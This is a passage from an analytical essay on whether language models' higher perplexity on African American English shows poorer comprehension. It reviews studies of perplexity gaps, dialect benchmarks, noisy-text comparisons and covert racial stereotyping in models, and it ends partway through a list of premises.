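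Perplexity most resembles accentedness, because it measures how far a text departs from what the model has learned to expect. It also has something in common with comprehensibility, since people tend to read improbable words more slowly. But it does not resemble intelligibility, which requires checking a listener's answer against what the speaker said. (Comprehension asks for even more than an accurate transcript. Someone could write down "She BIN married" perfectly and still think that she was divorced.)

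The distinction matters for bias because a rating of comprehensibility may itself reflect prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a Black speaker giving an alibi as less comprehensible, more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used AAE. The listeners may have thought worse of the speaker because they had trouble following AAE, or they may equally have reported more trouble because they thought worse of the speaker. The ratings don't show which came first, but a test of what the listeners had understood would at least show whether the trouble was real. Such trouble is sometimes real, and Hofmann and colleagues also cite work on criminal cases in which people mistranscribed or misunderstood AAE speakers.

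### What good prediction requires

Perplexity is still some evidence of comprehension, because much of what helps a model predict a text also helps it interpret one. To predict "she finna help" rather than "she finna helped", a model must have learned something about how AAE speakers use "finna". If the next sentence is about packing a bag to go and help, having learned that "finna" means "about to" makes that sentence easier to predict too. A model that has learned nothing about a dialect will predict the text badly and have no basis for choosing one interpretation over another. Prediction and comprehension should therefore improve together over a wide enough range, from no knowledge of the dialect to fluency.

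The results from Hu and colleagues support part of this case. The models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in most pairs, and the differences in log-probability tended to be larger where people saw larger differences in acceptability. Probabilities therefore contain information about grammar, at least when the comparison controls for the message.

Hu and colleagues also defend using probabilities instead of asking the model directly. A model that had never seen the word "grammatical" might know a language's grammar perfectly well and still be unable to say whether a sentence was grammatical. They compare such a test to judging a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. The same concern applies to GPT-2 and the other older models in Hofmann and colleagues' perplexity comparison. Most of them were not trained to follow instructions, so they might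 fail a quiz about AAE for unrelated reasons. Perplexity at least tests such models on the task they learned.

However, a model can get better at predicting a text without learning what it needs to interpret a particular part of it. It can learn that a plain verb tends to follow "finna" without learning that "finna" means the action is about to happen. It can also lower its perplexity on AAE tweets by getting better at predicting "lol", "cus" and verbs that end in "-in", which affect the average more than BIN because they are much more common. Lower perplexity is a reason to expect better comprehension in general, but it does not show what the model has learned.

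Researchers could learn more from the same probabilities by comparing sentences within AAE. A model that has learned how habitual "be" works should assign a higher probability to "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" than to the version with a single pool, which AAE grammar rules out. Both sentences are in the same dialect, so the effect of AAE's rarity in the training text would largely cancel out. The remaining difference would be better evidence of grammatical knowledge than the gap between AAE and SAE, although changing the number of pools also slightly changes the meaning.

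Measuring how surprisal changes over the course of a text would also help. If a model has learned AAE well, surprisal should be high at the first clear sign of the dialect and lower at later AAE forms, whereas if it has learned little AAE, surprisal would stay about as high at each new form. Average perplexity combines the surprisal that arises before the model has identified the dialect with the surprisal that arises because it hasn't learned the dialect well, and only the latter suggests a problem with comprehension.

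### Familiarity, processing and understanding

Hofmann and colleagues use several words for what perplexity measures. In the methods sections of both the preprint and the *Nature* article, they call it "familiarity" with AAE. In a figure caption in both versions, they describe perplexity as a measure of how successfully a model is "processing" a text. They use "understanding" in the preprint's results and in the caption to its table of perplexity scores, but changed the word to "processing" in the results of the *Nature* article.

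"Familiarity" is the most accurate of the three terms, because it means only that the text resembles what the model has learned to predict. "Processing" could mean either prediction or comprehension, so the change to this word in *Nature* removes an unsupported claim but does not make fully clear what the perplexity score shows. "Understanding" requires evidence that the model recovered the right message, which perplexity alone cannot provide.

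The preprint's supplement, which relies most heavily on the word "understand", states that models "understand the noisy text considerably worse than the AAE text" and offers the gap in perplexity as proof. It uses this inference as part of its case that poor comprehension does not cause the prejudice. The main text of the *Nature* article by Hofmann and colleagues draws a narrower conclusion from the noisy text, that a general dislike of departures from SAE cannot adequately explain the stereotypes. For that argument, it is enough to show how familiar a text is to a model, because the argument concerns how far the text departs from the standard. The conclusion about comprehension needs the further premise that a text which is harder for a model to predict is also harder for it to understand.

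## How large the perplexity gap is, and where it comes from

Since at least 2021, researchers have found that language models predict AAE less well than SAE. On texts matched for meaning, perplexity is typically 1.6 to 3.1 times as high for AAE as for SAE. Part of the gap comes from factors that could affect comprehension, such as how little AAE a model was trained on, and part comes from spelling or from how the researchers prepared the texts.

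### Early measurements on tweets

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) introduced Gopher, a family of DeepMind models with up to 280 billion parameters. They measured each model's perplexity on the two sets of tweets in TwitterAAE. At every model size, perplexity was higher on the tweets aligned with African American demographics. Perplexity fell on both sets as model size increased, but at roughly the same rate, so the gap did not close.

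A year later, Liang and colleagues used the same tweets in HELM, a benchmark that compares many models on many tasks (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022). They reported bits per byte, which avoids the distortions that tokenizers cause. The best model on these tweets, Meta's OPT-175B, scored 1.506 bits per byte on the white-aligned set and 2.114 on the African American one, 40% more.

These models are now old, and neither study compared texts with the same meaning. TwitterAAE also includes only users whose wording closely fits one group, so it leaves out people who speak AAE but tweet mostly in SAE. The perplexity gap between its two sets is probably larger than the gap between the average tweets of AAE speakers and those of everyone else.

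### Level, difference and ratio

Whether a gap closes as models grow depends on how one measures it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small and a large model score as follows:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on SAE | 100 | 20 |
| Perplexity on AAE | 300 | 60 |
| Difference | 200 | 40 |
| Ratio | 3 | 3 |

The large model predicts AAE far better than the small model does, and even better than the small model predicts SAE. The difference between AAE and SAE perplexity is four fifths smaller for the large model, but the ratio between them is the same. The gap in cross-entropy is 1.1 nats per token for both models.

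Perplexity on AAE matters most for judging how well a model predicts AAE, while its ratio to perplexity on SAE matters most for judging whether AAE still lags behind. The Gopher result is easy to misread if these two measures are confused. If "the same rate" means the same proportional rate, perplexity on AAE fell considerably while the ratio stayed constant.

### The gap on meaning-matched texts

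Yang measured the gap in newer models, using the cleaned-up ReDial problems. These were the base versions of the nine models from the tokenizer experiment, before any training to follow instructions. All nine predicted the AAE versions of the problems less well than the SAE versions. The gap averaged about 0.56 nats per token, which makes perplexity about 1.75 times as high on AAE as on SAE. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats across models, or ratios of 1.6 to 1.9. Human feedback cannot have caused this gap, since the models had not received any.

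Yang also compared three collections of paired texts, this time including instruction-tuned models and some larger ones:

| Texts | Typical ratio of AAE to SAE perplexity | Pairs in which AAE was harder to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Passages converted to AAE by the Multi-VALUE rules | 3.13 | 100% |
| AAE tweets and their SAE translations | 2.89 | 92% |
| ReDial problems | 1.65 | 96% |

(The ratios are medians, which is one reason the ReDial figure is a little below 1.75.)

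Perplexity rises less on ReDial texts after changes of any kind, so the smaller ratio for ReDial does not mean that models know the dialect of maths problems better than the dialect of tweets. When Yang replaced 5% of the characters in the SAE versions at random, perplexity tripled on the Multi-VALUE passages but rose by only 36% on ReDial. The ratio in one collection is therefore a poor guide to the ratio in another.

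The ReDial gap may also be larger than dialect alone would make it, because the models may have seen some of the SAE problems in training. Those problems come from public benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school maths questions from 2021, while the AAE rewrites are newer and rarer. Yang replaced the function names in the programming problems to make memorised answers less useful, but a model could still recognise the rest of the wording.

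### Topics and translations

The tweets in TwitterAAE are unpaired, so the Gopher and HELM gaps partly reflect differences in what the two groups wrote about rather than in how well a model understands each dialect. Pairing texts by meaning removes most of this effect. Yang checked the pairs with an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the AAE tweets averaged 0.92 against their translations, while unrelated texts averaged 0.41. The perplexity gap persists in these pairs, so topic cannot be the main cause.

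Translation introduces a different problem, because translators tend to tidy up a tweet as well as change its dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), an audit of six models, includes a tweet with the line "When Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp". The SAE version of this line has normal capitals, an apostrophe in "I'm", "than" for "Then" and "up" for "Upp". These corrections have nothing to do with AAE grammar, but all of them probably make the text easier to predict. When Yang capitalised letters at random in SAE tweets, the typical perplexity rose by 46%.

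A fairer comparison would standardise the spelling of the AAE tweet or keep its typing errors in the translation. Otherwise, part of the gap comes from how carefully people type on Twitter.

### Spelling and real unpredictability

HELM's example of an African American-aligned tweet is "IMA PAY OOMFS FONE BILL ,JUS KUZ I WANNA TALK TO HER". It is hard to predict mostly because of its spelling, capitals and Twitter slang ("oomf" is short for "one of my followers"). Unusual spelling can hurt comprehension only if the model fails to recognise the word. A model that correctly interprets "kuz" as "because" may still assign it a low probability.

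Part of the gap comes from spelling variation that even a perfect model of AAE could not fully predict. SAE has one accepted spelling for most words, while people who write AAE informally choose among several. If a word has three equally likely spellings, the choice among them adds 1.1 nats. Two such words in a 15-token tweet raise its perplexity by about 16%. More training can remove this part of the gap only by teaching the model the habits of individual writers.

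Spelling explains only part of the gap. The Multi-VALUE rules mostly change grammar, and the texts they produce still have about three times the perplexity of the originals. Some of that increase may be because rule-made AAE can sound unnatural even to a fluent speaker. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, hid phrases in paired AAE and SAE texts and measured how well models filled them in. The models generally did worse on AAE. The largest gaps were for verb phrases, where one would expect trouble with grammar because habitual "be", the absent copula and "finna" all affect the verb.

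### Too little AAE in the training data

A shortage of AAE in training text is the source of the gap that bears most directly on comprehension. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that AAE is often both underrepresented and misrepresented in open pre-training datasets. Part of the shortage comes from filtering. C4, a widely used collection of web pages, leaves out any page that contains a word on a block list, which removes a disproportionate amount of AAE. Rae and colleagues also warned that removing toxic text can damage a model's performance on language by or about marginalised groups.

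A model trained on only a few examples of "finna" has had little chance to learn what it means. But rarity also raises perplexity even when a model understands the dialect well, so we can't tell from the gap alone how much of it comes from poor understanding and how much from rarity.

One of Yang's experiments suggests that training on SAE does not automatically carry over to AAE. Yang calculated how training on each ReDial problem would change a model's parameters and compared these changes. The similarity was 0.57 for two unrelated SAE problems but only 0.35 for the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem, so sharing a dialect apparently made the changes more similar than sharing a meaning did. However, the similarity was almost as low (0.36) between an SAE problem and a copy with 15% of its characters randomly deleted, so the measure may mainly reflect how the words look on the page.

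### Scoring dialect after dialect

Part of the surprisal on an AAE tweet arises before the model has identified the dialect. Conditional perplexity reduces this part. The researcher gives the model a context *c* and scores only the continuation *y*, which has *N* tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}(y\mid c)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln P(y_t\mid c,\,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

If the context is clearly in AAE, a model that knows the dialect should expect more AAE. The rarity of AAE in general then matters much less.

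*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* applied this method to 17,479 tweets from TwitterAAE, each with an SAE translation by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers split every tweet and its translation into a context and a continuation. They chose a point near the middle of the SAE text where the meaning shifted, and used a word-alignment program to find the matching point in the AAE text. Pairing each context with each continuation gave four combinations.

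The six models were instruction-tuned and had 14 to 70 billion parameters. Every model had a lower perplexity on the SAE continuation than on the AAE one, whether the context was in SAE or AAE.

The researchers also showed the models a context with both continuations and asked which one followed it best. The table gives results for a held-out part of the collection. The perplexities are for continuations that match their context, and the last two columns show how often each model chose the AAE continuation.

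| Model | Perplexity, SAE after SAE | Perplexity, AAE after AAE | Chose AAE after SAE | Chose AAE after AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 26.7 | 123.9 | 11% | 39% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 20.6 | 85.8 | 20% | 33% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 23.3 | 82.8 | 11% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 28.1 | 142.8 | 25% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 | 56.3 | 133.4 | 17% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.5 | 67.7 | 11% | 41% |

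Perplexity was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high for AAE text that followed AAE as for SAE text that followed SAE, so a large gap remained even with a few words of dialect context.

The shares in the last two columns change a lot with a different sample of the same tweets. On the full collection, Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation after an AAE context 63% of the time, and the DeepSeek model chose each continuation about half the time regardless of context. The paper does not explain the difference.

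### Do the models ignore the dialect of the context?

The audit's figures suggest that the models partly adapt to AAE context, contrary to its conclusion that they "fail to adapt". In the held-out set, every model chose the AAE continuation more often after an AAE context than after an SAE one, by 12 to 30 percentage points.

A measure of adaptation should compare the two contexts directly. If *a* and *b* are the AAE and SAE continuations, it would be

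$$\ln\frac{P(a\mid \text{AAE context})}{P(b\mid \text{AAE context})}-\ln\frac{P(a\mid \text{SAE context})}{P(b\mid \text{SAE context})}$$

A positive value means the AAE context made the AAE continuation relatively more likely. Anything that makes *a* unlikely after both contexts, such as an odd spelling, largely cancels out. The audit's main score instead adds up the model's preference for SAE across the two contexts, so a model that adapts a great deal can still score badly.

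The audit also assumes that an unbiased model would assign lower perplexity to AAE than to SAE after AAE text. That standard is too strict if AAE spelling varies. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to the writer continuing in AAE, and the continuation has five words with two equally likely spellings each. Each of the 32 possible versions then has a probability of 2.8%. If the same continuation can be written only one way in SAE, that version has a probability of 10%. The SAE version gets the lower perplexity even though the model correctly gives AAE the higher total probability.

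Many of the contexts must also have been short, since the tweets could be as short as ten words and the context was only about half of each. If the first half has no clear sign of AAE, the model has no basis for predicting it in the second. Bad joins between the two halves are a smaller concern. They would mostly make mismatched combinations harder to predict, including SAE after AAE, so they cannot explain why that combination had lower perplexity.

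### A preference or a failure to understand

Five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room" as a continuation of "But I ain't doing no dishes." Both continuations make sense and mean the same thing. A model could understand the context perfectly and choose either, so the preference for SAE is not evidence of a misreading. A test of comprehension would have needed a continuation that fits only a mistaken interpretation of the context.

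Another part of the audit suggests a preference. Using a technique called activation steering, the researchers calculated the average difference between a model's internal states after AAE contexts and after SAE contexts, then added a multiple of that difference to four of the model's layers while it ran. This raised the share of AAE continuations chosen after AAE contexts by 18 to 24 percentage points. Three native AAE speakers also compared text that the models had written with and without steering. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases, and the unsteered version in 10%. Because steering involves no further training, the models must already have been able to write more convincing AAE than they did by default.

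But steering lowered perplexity on AAE by only 4% to 13%. For Llama 3.1, the share of AAE choices rose from 41% to 65%, while perplexity on AAE fell from 67.7 to 64.1. So most of the perplexity gap seems to come from something other than the default that steering changed.

Other studies have found that models can handle AAE better than their usual output suggests. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked Black Americans to rate continuations of AAE texts. The participants rated those by GPT, Llama and Mixtral models at least as highly as the human originals for coherence and for sounding like something a Black American might say. On texts from recorded interviews, they thought the GPT and Llama continuations had more AAE features than the real ones, so these models may have exaggerated the dialect.

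*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested recognition and production on the same 100 interview excerpts. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at detecting five grammatical features of African American English (AAE), scoring 0.91 out of 1 on F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms. But when it wrote the next turn of each conversation, it used any of these features only 5.0% of the time, compared with 14% for the human speakers. With reasoning off, it was worse at detecting the features (0.69) but used them slightly more often (7.1%). The human figure is rough because it comes from only 100 turns, but a model can clearly be better at recognising AAE without writing more of it.

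Recognising a feature is easier than understanding it. The instructions named each feature, so a model could find habitual "be" by looking for "be" in an unusual place, without working out whether "Sue be singing" means that Sue is singing now.

The audit's best evidence of a problem with interpretation comes from a different task, labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral. To filter out bad translations, the researchers had Gemini turn each SAE version back into AAE. They kept only tweets whose new AAE version sounded natural to native speakers and got the same label as the original. The six models still labelled the SAE version of these tweets differently from the original 13% to 48% of the time. A model that understood both versions equally well should rarely do that. However, the comparison doesn't show which label was wrong, and some translations changed the tone. One turned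 "bull ish" into "nonsense", which a reader could fairly take as less angry.

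## Whether higher perplexity goes with poorer understanding

Both of Hofmann and colleagues' arguments from perplexity rely on the premise that the harder a text is for a model to predict, the less well the model understands it. Other researchers also take this for granted. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) describes perplexity as a natural measure of "comprehension difficulty" and reports that one collection of 17th-century Italian has, on average, 2.42 times the perplexity of the same text in modern Italian. This shows that the older Italian is harder for the models to predict, but they might still understand it well.

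Testing whether higher perplexity goes with poorer understanding requires a measure of understanding that does not come from the probabilities the model assigns to the text. Researchers have tried several, and each can mislead in a different way.

### Restating and defining

One test is to have a model restate an AAE text in SAE and ask people who know both varieties whether the meaning survived. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a version of T5 did this with tweets, Reddit posts, hip-hop lyrics, interviews and focus-group remarks, and also translated SAE into AAE. Four AAE speakers rated the results. Most of the models wrote more natural SAE than AAE, but their translations into SAE kept less of the original's meaning and tone than their translations into AAE did. Only translation into SAE requires a model to read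 AAE, so the models probably misread some of it.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. ChatGPT read the remote-past "been" in "been wilding since a juvi" as an ordinary "have been". GPT-4 turned "It used to be broken controllers", where "it" means "there", into "It used to be that controllers would break". Both forms look like ordinary SAE words, so they probably add little to perplexity. But the models seemed to interpret "ain't", double negatives and habitual "be" correctly. This weakens the incomprehension explanation, because habitual "be" evoked the strongest stereotypes of any feature Hofmann's team tested. However, the two studies mostly used different models.

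A model can also understand a text and restate it badly. These models tended to remove swear words, which changes the tone, but they also lost meaning in texts without offensive words. A model can also copy words it doesn't understand. T5 left "he faded" unchanged in its SAE version, so we can't tell whether it correctly interpreted the phrase as "he's high".

Asking for a definition prevents that kind of copying. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested whether models could define words from the dialect of Mainz, a German city. On average, the models defined 4.24% of the dialect words correctly, compared with 86.89% of English words. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, got 6.27%. The models clearly did not know most of the dialect words, though some of the gap may come from the difference between German and English, and a speaker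 would normally meet these words in a sentence that helps to explain them.

The 2023 study's other test, filling in hidden phrases, cannot serve as an independent check on perplexity, because the researchers scored it by the perplexity of the missing phrase. This test, too, resembles a test of comprehension, because a person fills a gap by following the meaning.

### Asking speakers whether the model understood

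Users can judge whether a chatbot's reply shows that it understood them. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal messages in ten varieties of English and had native speakers of each variety rate the replies on five-point scales. GPT-3.5's replies to the eight non-standard varieties, including AAE, scored 9% worse for comprehension than its replies to standard American and British English.

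The researchers also told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imitate the writer's style. Speakers rated GPT-4's imitations 10% better than GPT-3.5's for comprehension, but GPT-4's were also 18% more stereotyping.

Raters can judge comprehension only from the reply. A warm, vague reply to a letter about someone's weekend may hide a misreading, and a condescending reply may get a low comprehension score because it annoyed the rater. The messages also came from different sources, such as Reddit posts for the standard varieties and personal letters for several others, and each group of raters saw only its own variety. Some of the 9% may therefore reflect differences in the kind of message or in the raters' habits.

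### Answering the same question in two dialects

The ReDial reasoning problems from Lin and colleagues have known answers, so scoring them doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Every model they tested did worse on the AAE versions, and the drop was statistically significant for all but Llama 3 8B. Averaged over models, accuracy fell by about six percentage points in maths and in logic, seven in programming and nine in planning.

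Yang repeated the test in 2026 with newer models and a multiple-choice version of the problems. The table shows some results from both studies.

| Model | Tested by | Correct in SAE | Correct in AAE | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | Lin and colleagues | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | Lin and colleagues | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked directly | Lin and colleagues | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
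| OpenAI o1, a reasoning model | Lin and colleagues | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, step by step | Yang | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Largest Qwen 3 model, step by step | Yang | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5, step by step | Yang | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

GPT-5.5 got 8.9% of the SAE problems and 12.0% of the AAE ones wrong, about a third more in AAE. It did worse in AAE on all four kinds of problem. The gap is slightly larger than o1's in 2024, so there is no sign that it is closing among the best models, though the two versions of the benchmark are not identical.

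Some of these lost points have causes other than misreading. When GPT-4o was asked directly, about four fifths of its gap came from the planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3% in SAE to 31.2% in AAE. When told to reason step by step, it solved 66.2% of the same AAE problems, so it must have been able to read most of them. It probably failed when asked directly because it answered without working through the steps.

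The rewriting may also have caused some errors. In one AAE problem, a man sells 4 fewer boxes on Saturday than on Sunday, and on Sunday he sells "15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o read the quoted phrase as 15 more than on Saturday, which contradicts the first statement. Lin and colleagues count this as a reasoning error, but a person could easily read the sentence the same way. The speakers also reworded the instructions for marking the final answer, so a model might solve a problem and still be marked wrong because its answer was in the wrong form. Yang's multiple-choice version should have made this less likely.

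Other errors do look like misreadings. When told "you gon' write a python function, python_function", GPT-4o treated the sentence as a general statement and missed the instruction to give the function that name. Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each problem in SAE before answering. This generally improved scores in both dialects, but the models still did worse on rephrased AAE than on SAE without rephrasing. If the models had understood the AAE and only had trouble reasoning in it, rephrasing should have closed the gap. They probably lost some of the meaning when they read the original.

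### Comparing internal representations

Yang's study starts from the claim that models recognise AAE and SAE versions of a text as equivalent in meaning. The evidence is an embedding model's similarity scores, which averaged 0.92 for AAE tweets and their translations and above 0.98 for texts that the Multi-VALUE rules converted into AAE and four other dialects.

These scores come from EmbeddingGemma, a small model that Google built for comparing texts. It is related to the Gemma models that Yang tested on ReDial, but not to the Llama, Qwen or GPT models. Even if EmbeddingGemma understood AAE perfectly, that would not show that the other models did.

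Things other than meaning also affect the similarity score. Capitalising letters in SAE tweets doesn't change the words, but it reduced the score to between 0.70 and 0.79. Translations into other languages scored between 0.53 and 0.87, while tweets with 5% of their characters randomly replaced scored 0.96, higher than the AAE tweets. The rules that produced the 0.98 score often change only a few words of a text, so the score would be high whether or not the model understood the changes. A better test would check whether "Sue be singing" is closer to "Sue usually sings" than to "Sue is singing now".

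The similarity score is good enough to rule out large differences in meaning between paired texts, but using it to measure comprehension would lead to odd conclusions. Across all the changes Yang made to the tweets, those that raised perplexity more tended to leave the text more similar to the original (a correlation of 0.43). The translations probably explain much of this correlation, because several have both low similarity and the misleadingly low perplexity that tokenizers can produce.

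Yang also compared the internal states of the models that answered the questions. In the final layers, the AAE version of a ReDial problem produced states closer to those of the SAE original than any other meaning-preserving version did, but it also led to the most wrong answers. Similar internal states therefore don't guarantee that a model can use what it has read, and accuracy on questions, though flawed, is the better measure to compare with perplexity.

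### Between dialects

The best evidence for the premise comes from a comparison of six dialects. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on three benchmarks, using the Multi-VALUE rules to convert the questions into dialect and leaving the answer options in SAE. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ covers school science, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from accounting to religion.

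The table averages their results over the three benchmarks and, for accuracy, over the three models.

| Dialect | Average rise in perplexity | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 121% | 0.3 |
| Appalachian English | 241% | 0.8 |
| Southern English | 428% | 1.1 |
| AAE | 450% | 1.5 |
| Indian English | 1,249% | 1.9 |
| Singaporean English | 3,183% | 2.8 |

The dialects rank in the same order in both columns. The orders match slightly less closely on individual benchmarks. On BoolQ, for example, perplexity rose more for Southern English than for AAE, but accuracy fell less.

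The order partly reflects how much each set of rules changes. The Chicano rules altered 3,656 BoolQ questions and the Singaporean rules altered 9,323. Changing more of the grammar makes a question less predictable and harder to answer, so perplexity works here as a rough gauge of how far a text is from SAE. It is a poor guide to how much comprehension suffers. The rise in perplexity was about seven times as large for Singaporean English as for AAE, but the loss of accuracy was less than twice as large.

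The perplexities also came from a fourth model, trained on a public collection of web pages called FineWeb. The models that answered the questions might have given high perplexity to different dialects. Because a program wrote all six versions by the same method, they differ from each other less than real dialects do in spelling, vocabulary and style, and perplexity might rank texts by real speakers less neatly.

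Pan and colleagues emphasise much larger losses, of up to 21.6 points, but these count only the questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE, which makes a loss almost inevitable. On MMLU, Gemma 2B answered only 34.1% of the SAE questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When a change of wording led it to guess differently, some lucky right answers became wrong and some wrong answers became right, but the calculation leaves out the second group. The 21.6-point loss was Gemma's on MMLU in Singaporean English, but its accuracy over all the questions that the rules had changed was the same as in SAE.

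A similar problem makes Chicano English look like an exception to the ranking. When the same MMLU questions are compared in SAE and Chicano English, GPT-4o-mini loses about one point. One of their tables shows a loss of 6.1 points, more than on any other dialect, because it compares the 6,772 questions that the Chicano rules changed with a larger, easier set in SAE.

### Within a dialect

Perplexity is less likely to show which sentences within a dialect a model will misread. Pan and colleagues applied the rules one at a time. Among those a dialect always uses, replacing "there" with "it" did the most harm, reducing accuracy by 3.1 points on the questions it affected. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" to "is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid" but switched to "yes" when the question began "is it a difference". Leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun phrase reduced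 accuracy by only 1.0 point, and leaving out "the" rarely did any harm.

Perplexity might well rank these changes differently. Replacing "there" with "it" swaps one very common word for another, while leaving out "the" tends to raise perplexity, just as leaving out "is" does. But a reader who does not know the AAE use of "it" is likely to mistake it for the ordinary pronoun, whereas a missing "the" seldom changes the meaning of a question. Pan and colleagues report perplexity only for whole dialects, so their figures don't show how it ranks individual changes.

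Lin and colleagues found something similar in ReDial. The five tokens that best distinguished its AAE problems from its SAE ones were the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". "Up" is not distinctively AAE, but it appears in phrases such as "wrap it up", where the SAE problem has "encode the answer". The more of these tokens a problem contained, the more GPT-4o's performance tended to drop (a correlation of −0.32). A list of 12 better-known features, including "finna" and "ain't", had a slightly weaker correlation (−0.26). So ordinary words in unfamiliar phrases may cause at least as much trouble as recognizable dialect words.

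Neither correlation involves perplexity. A direct test would check whether a single model fails most often on the AAE problems whose text it predicts worst, after accounting for how hard each problem is in SAE. Without such a test, there is little basis for using perplexity to identify AAE sentences that a model has misunderstood.

### Between dialect and noise

The premise that higher perplexity goes with poorer understanding is weakest when AAE is compared with noisy text. Yang tested the nine instruction-tuned models from the tokenizer experiment on the AAE problems and on altered versions of the SAE problems. AAE lowered their accuracy by 3.09 points on average. (GPT-5.5's gap is the same.) Random character changes and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by between 0.04 and 1.23 points.

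The next table shows these losses alongside the typical perplexity of each version. It omits the translations because perplexity is not comparable across languages.

| Version of the problem | Perplexity relative to SAE | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 15% of characters deleted | 2.06 | 1.23 at most |
| AAE | 1.65 | 3.09 |
| SAE with random characters inserted (5%) | 1.58 | 1.23 at most |
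| SAE with random capitals | 1.41 | 1.23 at most |
| SAE with 5% of characters replaced | 1.36 | 1.23 at most |

The text with deleted characters had higher perplexity than AAE, but the models answered more of its questions correctly. If higher perplexity meant poorer understanding, they should have answered fewer correctly.

The perplexity ratios are medians across all 23 open models in Yang's study, including base models and some with up to 70 billion parameters, but the accuracy figures come from only nine of those models. In those nine, the ratio for deleted characters might not exceed the ratio for AAE, though the difference across all 23 (2.06 versus 1.65) is fairly large. Yang also measured the entropy of the nine models' next-token predictions. On average, AAE raised it by 0.29 nats and noise by 0.22 nats, and the figure for AAE was within the range for the different kinds of noise.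 AAE therefore lowered accuracy the most even though it was not unusually unpredictable by this measure either.

The small loss from deleting characters is surprising. Deletion at this rate would remove at least one digit from 28% of two-digit numbers, and Yang describes no exception for numbers. A maths problem with a missing digit has a different answer or no answer. The models may sometimes have worked out the original number from the answer options, and the smallest models probably failed many of the problems even in SAE, so their scores had less room to fall. The exact size of the difference between AAE and noise is therefore uncertain.

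Lin and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison in which the perplexities and the accuracies came from the same models. All three models had higher perplexity on AAE than on SAE:

| Model | Perplexity on SAE | Perplexity on AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.4 | 17.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 5.9 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 7.1 | 15.9 |

The researchers then added errors to the SAE problems, by replacing, deleting and adding characters and whole words, until the perplexity exceeded that of the AAE versions. At about the same perplexity, Llama and Phi-3 Medium solved fewer of the AAE problems than of the SAE problems with errors. Phi-3 Mini, the smallest model, did not show this difference.

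Lin and colleagues, including Valentin Hofmann, concluded that poor comprehension is not the only reason models do worse on AAE. They reasoned that if the noisy text and the AAE text have the same perplexity, the models must understand them equally well, so something else must cause the remaining gap. But this assumes that equal perplexity means equal understanding, which is the point in question. Without that assumption, the same result could mean that the models understood AAE less well than noisy text of equal perplexity. The misreadings that Lin and colleagues describe make this explanation at least as plausible.

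A less predictable text could be easier to understand. No model could have predicted which letters would be missing from "Jant's ducks lay 16 egs per day", so both errors add surprisal. But the sentence has only one sensible correction, and models' training text contains many typing errors. An AAE sentence may be more predictable, but a model that has not learned what "it" or "been" means in AAE cannot work out the message by correcting the spelling.

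The argument from noisy text relies on this kind of comparison. Hofmann and colleagues used tweets, older models and their own mixture of errors, so the results on ReDial do not prove them wrong. But where researchers have checked models' answers as well as perplexity, most of the evidence is against their argument.

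## The argument from model size

Earlier work had suggested that larger language models handle dialect better and can show less racial bias, so Hofmann and colleagues tested whether larger models were also less prejudiced against AAE speakers. They compared models with 60 million to about 180 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models predicted AAE better but did not stereotype its speakers less, and some stereotyped them more.

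Their main practical conclusion is that making models larger does not remove the prejudice. This follows from the stereotype scores alone, without the perplexity measurements. *Probing Covert Racism in Language Models Through the Lens of Dialect Prejudice* (Hofmann, 2024), the slides for a talk, also presents scale as one of two remedies that do not work.

A stronger conclusion is that poor understanding of AAE does not cause the stereotypes. In the preprint's supplement, Hofmann and colleagues write that their noisy-text results are "further evidence" for this, and the comparison of model sizes is the obvious candidate for the earlier evidence. The argument needs four premises:

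1. Larger models have lower perplexity on AAE.
2. Lower perplexity on AAE means better understanding of it.
3. Larger models show stronger covert stereotypes.
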